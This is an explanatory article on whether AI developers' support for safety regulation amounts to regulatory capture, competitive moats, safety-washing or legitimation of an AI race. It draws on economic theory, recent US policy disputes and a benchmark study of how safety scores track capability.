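# AI safety advocacy, regulatory moats and safety-washing

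## What regulatory capture, moats and safety-washing mean

Regulatory capture is the steering of public rules toward the private interests of the industry they govern, or of another special-interest group. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines and oil refiners. Since 2023, people have regularly raised it in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), because several frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability) have asked governments to regulate them.

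In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman took his side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

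A year later, a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked to the press. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that critics attacked the company again, this time for asking for too little. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent, foreseeable risk of either $1 billion in damage or some 50 deaths or serious injuries. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, called the draft a bad joke. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that it left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted Cimino and was not persuaded.

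When companies fight regulation, critics also attribute that to profit. Because self-interest can explain a developer's support or opposition, it is little help in assessing any particular rule, so narrower definitions are useful.

### Capture

George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* starts from the state's power to coerce, which firms lack. An industry may want the state to use that power in four ways: to pay it subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products (such as margarine, for butter producers), or fix prices. Cash subsidies are often a poor choice because new firms enter the industry to share them. By Stigler's figures, American quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Refiners still did better with quotas, because they would have had to split a subsidy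 with every new refinery.

Stigler concluded that an industry, as a rule, acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He treated burdensome rules that governments had imposed on an industry, such as the special taxes on whiskey, as exceptions. He also reported that politics can give small firms more influence than the market does, which doesn't fit well with the idea that big firms use the state to squeeze small ones. Under the oil quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners got import rights equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, while the largest got 3.8 percent.

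Stigler's evidence was thin. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and that his best statistical result can be explained without industry influence. Stigler found that states with longer rail journeys allowed heavier trucks. He attributed this to the railways, which competed with trucks mainly over short distances and so had less reason to oppose them where journeys were long. But thinly populated states would have long rail journeys anyway, and less reason to fear heavy trucks on their roads.

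Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a harder standard. In their definition an industry captures regulation when it repeatedly turns the rules, or their application, away from the public interest and toward its own, and does so by intent and action. Anyone alleging capture should therefore do three things:

- give an account of the public interest that could turn out to be wrong;
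- show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry;
- show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

A motive does not prove regulatory capture, and neither does the fact that a firm benefited. The textbook case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines. It admitted no new trunk carriers between its creation in 1938 and Stigler's article, and The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) used it as a warning about AI. Carpenter and Moss think the board's case probably comes closer to full proof than any other American one, but they still find proof of the industry's part in it elusive.

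People use "capture" for two different failures. In one, an agency that the legislature created to protect the public comes to share the industry's views. In the other, the industry gets what it wants written into the statute, so even an honest agency has to enforce a rule that favors the industry. Sacks was complaining about how state rules are made, not about a captured agency. Evidence of the first failure is in years of agency decisions, while evidence of the second has to be found in drafts, amendments and lobbying records.

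Capture can also occur when firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, against the public interest, which Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture." In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, they judge that industry pressure to shrink regulation is probably now considerably more common than pressure to expand it. So a developer that resists a bill can be accused of capture as fairly as one that requests it, and the accuser must show the same three things.

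Capture does not always make a rule worthless. Moss and Carpenter call capture strong if the loss it causes pushes a rule's benefits minus its costs below the cut-off, set at zero or more, for a rule worth having. The public would then do better to scrap or replace the rule. Capture is weak if the rule still meets the cut-off, which leaves it worse than it could have been but better than nothing.

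### How a rule can pay the firm it burdens

A regulatory moat is a barrier to competition that exists because established firms can bear a rule more easily than newcomers. The simplest source is a fixed compliance cost. A bill of $1 million a year is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 10 percent for one that takes in $10 million. An incumbent, meaning a firm that already holds a strong position in its market, might not mind such a rule. The usual explanation of why it might want one comes from antitrust economics.

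*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways a firm can hurt a competitor. It can price below cost until the rival fails, but this means losing money now in the hope of profits later, and a big firm loses money faster than a small one. Or it can raise the rival's costs, which works even if the rival survives. The rival produces less because each unit costs it more, and the dominant firm can immediately charge more or sell more. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

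The dominant firm can profit even from a rule that raises its own costs. If it keeps its output at *x*, and the rule raises the market price by Δ*p* and the firm's average cost by Δ*AC*, its profit changes by *x*(Δ*p* − Δ*AC*). For example, a rule that costs the firm 50 cents a unit increases its profit by 50 cents a unit if its rivals' higher costs push the price up by a dollar.

How far the large firm can raise its price depends on its customers. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) applies the model to government rules and works through the two extremes. If customers buy the same amount at any price, the large firm can raise its price by the full increase in its rivals' marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. If customers would stop buying at the smallest increase, the firm cannot raise its price at all. Open-weight models are ones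 whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Where a cheap one is nearly as good and falls outside a rule, customers can switch to it, so the rule probably makes a poor moat.

Salop and colleagues also insist that one regulation can both make consumers better off and enrich some producers. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. American law makes drug companies prove that a new drug is safe and effective, which large established firms can manage far better than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs drove many smaller banks out of the market. Such rules may still do good on balance. A moat is an effect of a rule, so finding one doesn't establish whether anyone intended it or whether the rule is worthwhile. Ruling out such an intention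 is easier to justify. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring monopoly profits, Salop and colleagues would reject those aims as an explanation for it.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In his short 1983 essay *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Bruce Yandle described what surprised him when he reviewed proposed regulations for the US government. He had expected to teach regulators some economics, but many of them already knew quite a bit. People from the regulated industries did not always oppose the costly rules, and some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them.

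His explanation has become a standard model. Two groups support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support them because they think Sunday drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because their legal competitors have to close. The Baptists supply reasons that a politician can repeat in public, and the bootleggers supply money. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that neither is enough alone.

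He added that the bootleggers care about details. They want a ban on Sunday *sales*, but a ban on Sunday *drinking*, which Baptists might also like, would ruin them. His favourite modern case was a 1977 amendment to American clean-air law that required expensive scrubbers on every new coal-fired power station, including those that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the producers of dirty, high-sulphur coal, because their cleaner competitors had just lost their advantage.

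The model predicts who will join a coalition and gives a reason to read a rule's clauses closely, but it doesn't show whether the rule is good. For example, a bootlegger's earnings from a Sunday closing law are not evidence of whether the law reduces drunkenness.

The bootleggers-and-Baptists model is also harder to apply when the same actor makes the moral argument and stands to profit. Yandle noticed this in the politics of the Kyoto climate agreement, where corn growers cited global warming to defend an ethanol subsidy. He wrote that bootleggers had started to wear Baptist costumes. An AI developer that asks for safety rules may be an even harder case, because its leaders can sincerely believe the moral argument and also own shares that would gain from the rules.

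### Three charges, and where they conflict

Critics of AI safety advocacy make at least three separate accusations. One, the moat charge, is that safety rules protect incumbents. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes this charge about technology law in general, citing Stigler to argue that the best-organised interests, here the big technology firms, will shape the rules meant to constrain them and that newcomers will suffer.

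The second accusation, safety-washing, concerns reputation. It means presenting a company, product or result as safer, or more devoted to safety, than it is. On this view, weak laws and public promises are useful to a developer because they change so little. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney made a similar argument when he advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new federal railway commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Carpenter and Moss, who reprint the letter, warn that it proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, not what the commission went on to do.

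The third charge is legitimation of racing, which means making rapid competition to build the most capable AI look acceptable because the racers seem careful. Anthropic says it is building a technology that it considers potentially among the most dangerous in history. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company calling this "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. A critic can accept that Anthropic is sincere and still object. Proof that a company's safety work is real answers the charge of safety-washing, but it may strengthen the charge of legitimation, since a race among visibly careful companies is easier to accept.

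The charges of building a moat and seeking reputational cover are often made together, but they are not always compatible. The first is that the rules burden rivals, while the second is that they constrain nobody. A reporting law that costs a startup almost nothing cannot be much of a moat, and a permit system that keeps startups out is more than reputational cover. Both charges can apply to the same rule if it demands paperwork that small firms cannot afford but leaves everyone's models as dangerous as before. That may well be true of some clauses, but anyone who claims it has to show both that small firms cannot afford to comply and that the rule does not make models safer.

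### The vocabulary of AI rules

A licensing rule bars anyone from training or releasing a model without prior government permission. A disclosure rule is less demanding because the developer can proceed without permission but must publish or report certain information, such as its safety procedures. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the state laws that now impose transparency and safety duties on frontier developers.

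Many such rules apply only above a coverage threshold, which is an amount of computing, spending or revenue. Computing is usually measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations, and the total used in training measures a model's scale. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Thresholds exist partly to spare small firms, but Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that, as the frontier moves, a fixed threshold that covers only the largest models today will later cover ordinary ones, and with them smaller companies that may be unable to comply. He would rather regulate the companies at the frontier than the models.

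A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do when it finds them. It may begin as a voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law enforces directly. Independent evaluators are outside organizations that test a developer's models or review its safety practices.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. A company might want it so that it can deal with one set of rules instead of fifty, or to replace strict rules with lax ones. Carpenter and Moss describe it as a favourite tool of deregulation under President George W. Bush.

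### Main events, 2023 to 2026

Koonin covers the federal orders in this list, and Lansing the two Californian bills and Anthropic's share filing.

- May 2023: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, suggests licensing to a US Senate subcommittee.
- July 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies promise, at a summit in Seoul, to publish safety frameworks.
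- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill.
- December 2025: President Trump signs an order that seeks to preempt state AI laws.
- January 2026: SB 53, a weaker successor to SB 1047, takes effect in California.
- June 2026: Trump orders a voluntary scheme for federal model testing and rules out mandatory licensing.
- October 2026: Anthropic's draft bill leaks, not long after Amodei's essay on pacing frontier development.
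- Late October 2026: Anthropic files the papers for a first sale of shares to the public.

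## The case that safety rules protect the leading companies

The strongest form of the moat charge allows that everyone involved may be honest. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, grants that many AI safety advocates are sincere and says it would be unfair to accuse them of seeking to capture regulators. It instead applies Yandle's model of bootleggers and Baptists, in which advocates who fear AI and companies that fear competition can want the same law for different reasons. The law then burdens newcomers, even if nobody intended it to.

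### From public fear to private advantage

Governments know much less about frontier models than the companies that train them do. Legislators writing a rule have to ask the industry what a dangerous model looks like, how to test for it, and which developers the rule should cover. The R Street Institute points out that a company can use this advantage to shape the legal categories so that the cost of complying falls on somebody else.

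There is some evidence that companies have this kind of influence. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how the AI industry affects policy. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials take up, came up in 15 of the interviews, and information management in 9. But these experts mostly worried that capture would lead to weak regulation or none at all. The study therefore supports the claim that companies influence the rules, but offers little evidence that they use this influence to make rules heavier.

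Public fear creates demand for rules. Dickinson describes a cycle in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then legislate, and he traces it from the printing press through elevators and comic books to ChatGPT. The R Street Institute cites a Pew poll in which 57 percent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high and only 25 percent rated its benefits as high, and it counts over 1,500 AI-related bills in state legislatures in a single year. A politician who votes for one of these bills can say that she is protecting the public, so she risks little by doing an incumbent a favour. Most people who make the moat argument think the danger is exaggerated, but a real danger would create the same opportunity.

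Legislators in a hurry tend to copy existing practice, which in this case is that of the leading companies. In June and July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), all three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and some body to certify that developers comply. Their companies already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that certification would require. A law might require every developer of a powerful model to hire an outside tester, maintain a security team and publish a safety framework. This would add some paperwork for a company that already does all of these things, but a newcomer would have to put them all in place before it could sell anything.

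In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), regulatory adviser Eric Miller uses the example of a ten-person startup to argue that only wealthy companies could afford independent testing. Even people who favour strict rules take this worry seriously. *Certified Safe* (2024), which describes how government approval of frontier models might work, notes that several analyses expect approval to concentrate development in large organisations. The rules may also do the most harm to people who have not yet founded their companies and so have no lobbyist.

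The usual explanation for why a leading developer would want safety rules is that its lead is fragile. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) describes frontier models as expensive to train, out of date within months and hard to tell apart, while open and Chinese competitors give away models that are nearly as good. The R Street Institute reports that prices, adjusted for quality, have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argues that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly". These pressures give any company with a large lead and high costs a reason to want a moat, including companies that oppose regulation.

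The R Street Institute mentions a second motive. A company may help write a mild law because it expects a harsher one otherwise. This motive would lead to much of the same behaviour as the wish for a moat, including early and public support for regulation, but it harms rivals only if the mild law happens to burden them.

Coverage thresholds weaken the argument considerably. In August 2026 Amodei replied to his critics that many of the rules Anthropic had backed exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget, or apply only to cutting-edge models (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Such a rule would not apply to Miller's ten-person startup. Critics can still cite Ball's point about fixed thresholds, but a better reply is to look at who the serious challengers are.

 

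The threat to a frontier developer's prices comes from well-funded companies six months behind, not from ten-person startups, and those companies may well be above the threshold.

### Why open-weight developers could lose most

A company that sells access to a model over the internet keeps the model on its own servers. It can log what customers ask for and close the account of someone who seems to be planning an attack. It can also correct a fault for everybody at once by changing the version it serves, or switch the model off if the fault is bad enough.

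A company that releases a model's weights gives all of this up. Anyone who downloads the files can copy them, run them on a private machine and retrain the model, for example to remove the refusals its maker trained into it. The maker can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and usually does not know who has the old one.

A rule might require every developer to monitor misuse, repair dangerous faults and withdraw a model when the government orders it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply, at some expense. A developer that releases its model's weights cannot comply after release, so the rule works as a ban on releasing them, even if the legislature never mentioned open models. Exempting small firms does not remove this objection, because large companies cannot recall downloaded files either. An open model close to the frontier may also exceed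 any threshold meant for frontier models, even though its maker may earn little from it.

The same facts also support such a rule on safety grounds. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it matters a great deal that nobody can undo its release. So a critic who cites the heavier burden on open developers as a sign of capture has to show that it exceeds what the extra risk justifies. That depends on how dangerous the model is and how much a free copy adds to what people can already do.

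Open models can also weaken a moat by offering a cheap substitute, and Miller lists restrictions on them first in what he calls Amodei's "Safety Playbook". He cites Amodei's Senate testimony that open-source models were "going down a very dangerous path", and expects that suppressing them would push business customers into buying access from companies like Anthropic. But the proposal he objects to would let the federal government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, including closed models. Amodei has since said, in the post that Kahn reported, that he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks, which is vague enough to fit either light or severe rules.

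Chinese developers complicate this argument because they provide some of the strongest free competition, and an American law on releasing models would not stop them from publishing weights. Unless the law also kept American customers from using those weights, it would remove domestic open developers but leave the cheapest substitutes in place.

### Metcalf on why AI is prone to capture

The fullest academic treatment of the problem is *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), by the philosopher Thomas Metcalf. He defines capture as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly. Unlike Carpenter and Moss's definition, his requires injustice, so a rule adopted for good reasons that helps a large firm only as a side effect would not count.

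Metcalf thinks AI safety has enormous potential for capture, and he points to three features of the field. The technology is complex, so outsiders struggle to check what companies tell them. The stakes seem very high, which makes people willing to accept strong measures. And a few large firms hold much of the power. He adds that support for regulation is broad, between 62 and 79 percent in the surveys he cites. He sees this support as a reason for care as well as a point in regulation's favour, because a safety law the public wants can still serve the wrong people.

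Besides raising prices, he expects that captured rules could entrench the incumbents, stifle competition and put unjust barriers in front of smaller developers, which would also harm the public. He presents this as an argument for caution, and it concerns how susceptible the field is to capture. A field can be very prone to capture without any particular rule in it being captured, so his paper gives a reason to inspect SB 1047 or a licensing bill closely but does not establish whether either is captured.

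Metcalf also reviews proposals for preventing capture and finds them insufficient or underdeveloped. Two proposals from other authors show how hard the problem is. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by Jack Clark and the law professor Gillian Hadfield, would have governments set the goals and license private regulators, which would compete for AI companies' business. Clark and Hadfield hope this would put an extra layer between industry and government, and that private regulators would expose competitors who cheat. They concede that the private regulators might collude, or fail to stay independent of the companies they regulate. The second danger seems serious, because a company that can choose its regulator has a reason to choose a lenient one. The proposal also has a tie to the industry, since Clark later co-founded Anthropic.

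Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding for AI research and policy work, stricter transparency and ethics requirements, and better access to policymakers for civil society. These measures would address officials' dependence on companies for knowledge, which is where the moat argument starts. But they would take years and a lot of public money, and legislators would have to adopt them under pressure from the same companies' lobbyists.

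### Who makes the charge

The accusation that safety rules protect the leading companies is about as old as the public debate over ChatGPT. The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* made it in May 2023, the same month Altman suggested licensing to the Senate.

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen borrowed Yandle's model by name in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. The bootleggers, in his account, were chief executives who would make more money if regulation turned them into a cartel of government-approved vendors, protected from startups and open-source software. He expected them to beat the Baptists, as he thought the big banks had done with the Dodd-Frank reforms. Andreessen wanted the large AI companies to build as fast as they could, without government protection, and he wanted open models to spread freely. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz,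 makes its money by investing in technology startups.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, accused some large technology companies of bad faith in October 2023. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that they were stirring up fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. The strongest form of the argument that safety rules protect leading companies doesn't depend on bad faith. The same month, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. Writing on the social network X, he also told researchers who warned of catastrophe that they were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. He feared a different catastrophe, in which a handful of companies would control AI. At the time, Ng ran a fund that builds AI startups, and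 LeCun's employer was giving away its Llama models.

US Vice President JD Vance, himself a former venture capitalist, put the point more mildly at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, the government should consider whether those rules would benefit the people or the incumbent. Harrison (2025), in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?*, quoted the speech and matched each company's position to its interests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had put billions into closed models and would sell more computing if those models beat open ones. Meta favoured open models because it wanted better AI in its own products, such as Instagram and WhatsApp. The same method explains Harrison's own position equally well, since he is a partner in a venture firm that backs young companies.

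In October 2025, David Sacks attacked Anthropic in reply to Clark, who had shared an essay saying that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Lee (2025) noted in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that Sacks was a venture capitalist as well as an official. By August 2026 he had left his White House post and was arguing against any AI agency. According to Kahn, he called the idea "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China went ahead. Kahn was unconvinced, and pointed out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000.

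That August exchange also shows how weak the evidence of intent can be. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Carpenter and Moss would want much stronger evidence than a disputed, second-hand remark.

In September 2026, the columnist Timothy Carney argued in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (Carney, 2026) that "capture" is the wrong word, because industry created the rules and so already controls them. He objects to companies writing the laws, not to their winning over agencies later. Anthropic's draft bill, leaked a few weeks later, was a literal example, though critics attacked it mainly for requiring too little of the company.

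Critics on the left who make this charge also demand more regulation. An essay in The New Republic calls for stringent rules on Anthropic and OpenAI but warns that their chief executives have a financial interest in rules that preserve their business. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, considers Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but would not leave the solution to those two companies. Dayen and Stoller (2026), in *Organized Money*, say the AI giants want all the money in the world and "absolutely no liability". A company that wants immunity is trying to escape a burden, which is closer to corrosive capture than to a moat.

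The critics therefore propose very different remedies. Dickinson would rely on courts and general law, arguing that fraud committed with AI is still fraud. The R Street Institute prefers private governance, in which competing bodies set standards and lose business if their assurances prove worthless. Its models are insurers and credit-rating agencies. The rating agencies are an awkward choice because they gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, while the issuers paid their fees. Private governance may also let the very firms that Carney complains about write the rules. In October, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that the leading AI companies were creating a national structure to govern themselves.

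### What the view predicts

If leading developers use safety rules to protect their position, their support should depend on the details of each rule:

- Leading developers of closed models should support testing, certification and monitoring duties, above all where they already do the work.
- They should resist liability for harm, because their exposure to it grows with their sales.
- Startups, their investors and open-weight developers should oppose those duties but tolerate rules that bind only the largest companies.
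- Cloud companies should side with the developers they have invested in.
- A company that falls behind, or that switches between open and closed models, should change its mind about the rules.

The best test of this argument is whom a safety law exempts. A moat has to keep out a company's nearest rivals and cheap open substitutes, so a company that wants one should push for low thresholds and for duties that open developers cannot meet. If a leading developer instead spends money and political capital on a law that exempts those competitors, the desire for a moat cannot explain its support, though it may still be trying to head off a harsher law.

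## The case that safety talk gives cover to the companies and their race

A company that hopes to prevent a harsh law has to persuade legislators, customers and its own employees that it is already being careful. This need to persuade is the basis for two charges, that companies are safety-washing and that their safety talk legitimizes a race. Both charges come mostly from people who want stricter rules.

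### What counts as safety-washing

The term "safetywashing" is modeled on "greenwashing", the environmentalists' word for companies making themselves look greener than they are. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 essay on the web forum LessWrong, proposed the term for companies and projects that misleadingly present themselves as more useful to AI alignment than they are. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) One reader commented that people in AI ethics were already using the term in 2018.

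The essay opens with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Chevron reportedly spends little on the butterflies and many millions of dollars on television ads about them. A second example, hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels, is more instructive because nobody has to be lying. The essayist guesses that the signs help the environment a little, and that some of the people who put them up care about it. But hotels might care less about wasted water if their utility bills were lower.

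Safety-washing can be just as sincere. The essay mentions a startup that was training models to use every API (an interface through which one program controls another) and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As the essayist understood it, the startup reasoned that this work would gather feedback about what people want. That may be true, but the startup would presumably have gathered the same feedback just to make its product work.

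A company can also work on safety problems whose solutions improve its product, or set up a safety team, show it to journalists and never let it delay a launch. This is easier because the word "safety" is vague, covering both a chatbot that avoids slurs and one that refuses to help build a weapon. Some of this does good, but people who would have pressed for more may relax, and a competitor that spends heavily on real precautions gets no extra credit for them.

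### When a safety score measures something else

Outsiders can check what a company's safety scores measure, even though they can rarely tell how much the company cares about safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied many common benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, to find out whether the safety benchmarks measured anything beyond how capable a model is. Most of the team behind the paper, which is titled *Safetywashing* like the essay, worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco.

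They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, which covered subjects such as school mathematics and medicine, and put all the tests on the same scale. They then used a standard method, principal component analysis, to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. If *z*<sub>ij</sub> is model *i*'s rescaled score on test *j*, and *w*<sub>j</sub> is that test's weight, the model's capability score is:

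*C*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *w*<sub>j</sub> *z*<sub>ij</sub>

This single number accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in the test results. Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking on each safety benchmark with their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other.

To decide what counted as a high correlation, they measured how strongly the capability tests correlated with one another. The average was 67.5 percent, so a safety benchmark at that level is about as closely tied to capability as another capability test would be. They treated anything under 40 percent as low. In the results below, a higher score on a benchmark always means a safer model.

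| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising very capable models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
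| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user wants | −66.8% |

A developer could therefore raise its scores on QuALITY, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench just by training a bigger model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety. The bigger model would probably do worse on sycophancy.

Calibration is an example of how this can happen without anyone intending it. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the probability a model states and what turns out to be true, so lower is better. If one model is right 90 percent of the time and always states 90 percent confidence, and another is right 60 percent of the time and always states 60 percent, both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are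 0.09 and 0.24. The score therefore reflects accuracy as well as calibration. Across the language models in the study, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 percent, compared with only 20.1 percent for a purer measure of calibration error.

Ren and colleagues also say Google DeepMind made this kind of mistake with BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. One set of BBQ questions leaves the answer open, so a biased model falls back on stereotypes. In a companion set, the text supplies the answer, so it mostly tests reading. Scores on the companion set had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability, and BBQ's creators had presented it as a contrast to the ambiguous questions. Google DeepMind still reported its improved results on the companion set as a safety metric.

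These figures are for models from early 2024, ranging from a tiny Qwen model to Llama-3 70B, so differences in size probably drove much of the correlation. Today's leading models are much closer in ability, so a gap in their safety scores could reflect differences in safety training. A benchmark that tracks capability is still useful, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods misleads fewer people, whatever the reason for the improvement. But it would be misleading for the developer to attribute that improvement to a special effort. It would be more honest to report the gain beyond what the model's capability predicts, and by that standard a developer that had reduced sycophancy while scaling up could have claimed credit.

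### Using safety techniques to argue against legal duties

A good reputation is worth more to a company if it also reduces the company's legal obligations. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) builds on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 account of file-sharing software. Wu described two ways to reduce the burden of a law: designing a product so that the law doesn't apply to it, and getting the law changed, mainly by lobbying. Yew and Judge argue that AI companies use privacy and safety techniques in both ways. They do not claim that the techniques fail at their stated purposes.

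One of their cases is Google's response to the first draft of the European Union's AI Act in 2021. The case concerns a group of privacy techniques that includes federated learning. In ordinary training, a company collects data on its own servers. In federated learning, it sends the model to users' devices, each device trains a copy on the data it holds, and the company combines the resulting adjustments. The raw data never leave the device, which improves privacy.

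Article 10 of the draft Act set requirements for training datasets, and Article 64 provided for direct access to them. Google asked legislators to put privacy techniques first. It argued that some systems using these techniques could not "demonstrate compliance with dataset requirements", and that it could not hand over data it never handled. This may have been true, but the company itself would choose the design that created the obstacle, and the more developers adopted such designs, the less regulators could inspect. Yew and Judge add that the same design can hide where data came from, which makes it harder for copyright holders to enforce their rights.

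Google got part of what it wanted. The final Act does not explicitly exempt privacy techniques, but it lets companies limit what they reveal in dataset summaries to protect trade secrets. Google had also asked the EU in the same filing to leave open-source software out of scope, and the final text exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under a few other provisions. This is well short of proof of capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the filing shows what Google wanted but Yew and Judge do not trace how legislators came to agree.

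Their second argument concerns evaluations, the tests developers run to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. OpenAI told US officials in 2023 that the science of these tests was "nascent". In 2024 Amodei wrote of California's SB 1047 that this immaturity "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yet OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks both rely on such tests to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, and Anthropic's describes them as providing "strong evidence" about a model's skills. Yew and Judge see a loop in which companies treat the tests as scientific enough to justify self-regulation but too new to put into law, so funding more research always seems the sensible policy.

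The two positions can be consistent, because a company can replace a bad test next month, while a legislature may need years to amend a statute. But this argument should weaken as the science matures, and a developer that makes it sincerely should be able to say how good the tests must get before it would accept a binding rule.

Companies that resist regulation can use the same methods. Meta called its Llama models "open-source", and news outlets repeated the label, though many people dispute it because Meta did not disclose enough about the models. Yew and Judge point out that the label could put Meta in a less burdensome legal category without Meta providing the transparency people associate with open software.

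If safety-washing is common, we would expect companies to favour precautions that also help sell the product, and to drop others when they start to delay launches. Their record on voluntary promises is the obvious place to check. We would also expect them to publicise the safety scores that rise with each bigger model, say little about those that fall, and cite voluntary measures as a reason not to make the same measures compulsory. If a developer asked for its own safety framework to become law, with penalties, that would be strong evidence against the charge, provided the framework required something the developer would not do anyway.

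### How real care could speed up a race

The legitimation charge, which applies even to a company whose care is real, has four steps:

1. The company's reputation for care attracts talented people who would otherwise hesitate to build something so dangerous. It also attracts investors and earns the trust of officials.
2. With more talent, money and freedom, the company builds more capable models sooner.
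3. Rivals respond by speeding up their own work.
4. Each company then cites the others as its reason for not slowing down.

Remmelt Ellen applied the first step to individual careers in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* (2024). Ellen argued that safety researchers do more harm than good by joining Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, partly because a serious-looking safety effort helps these companies recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers.

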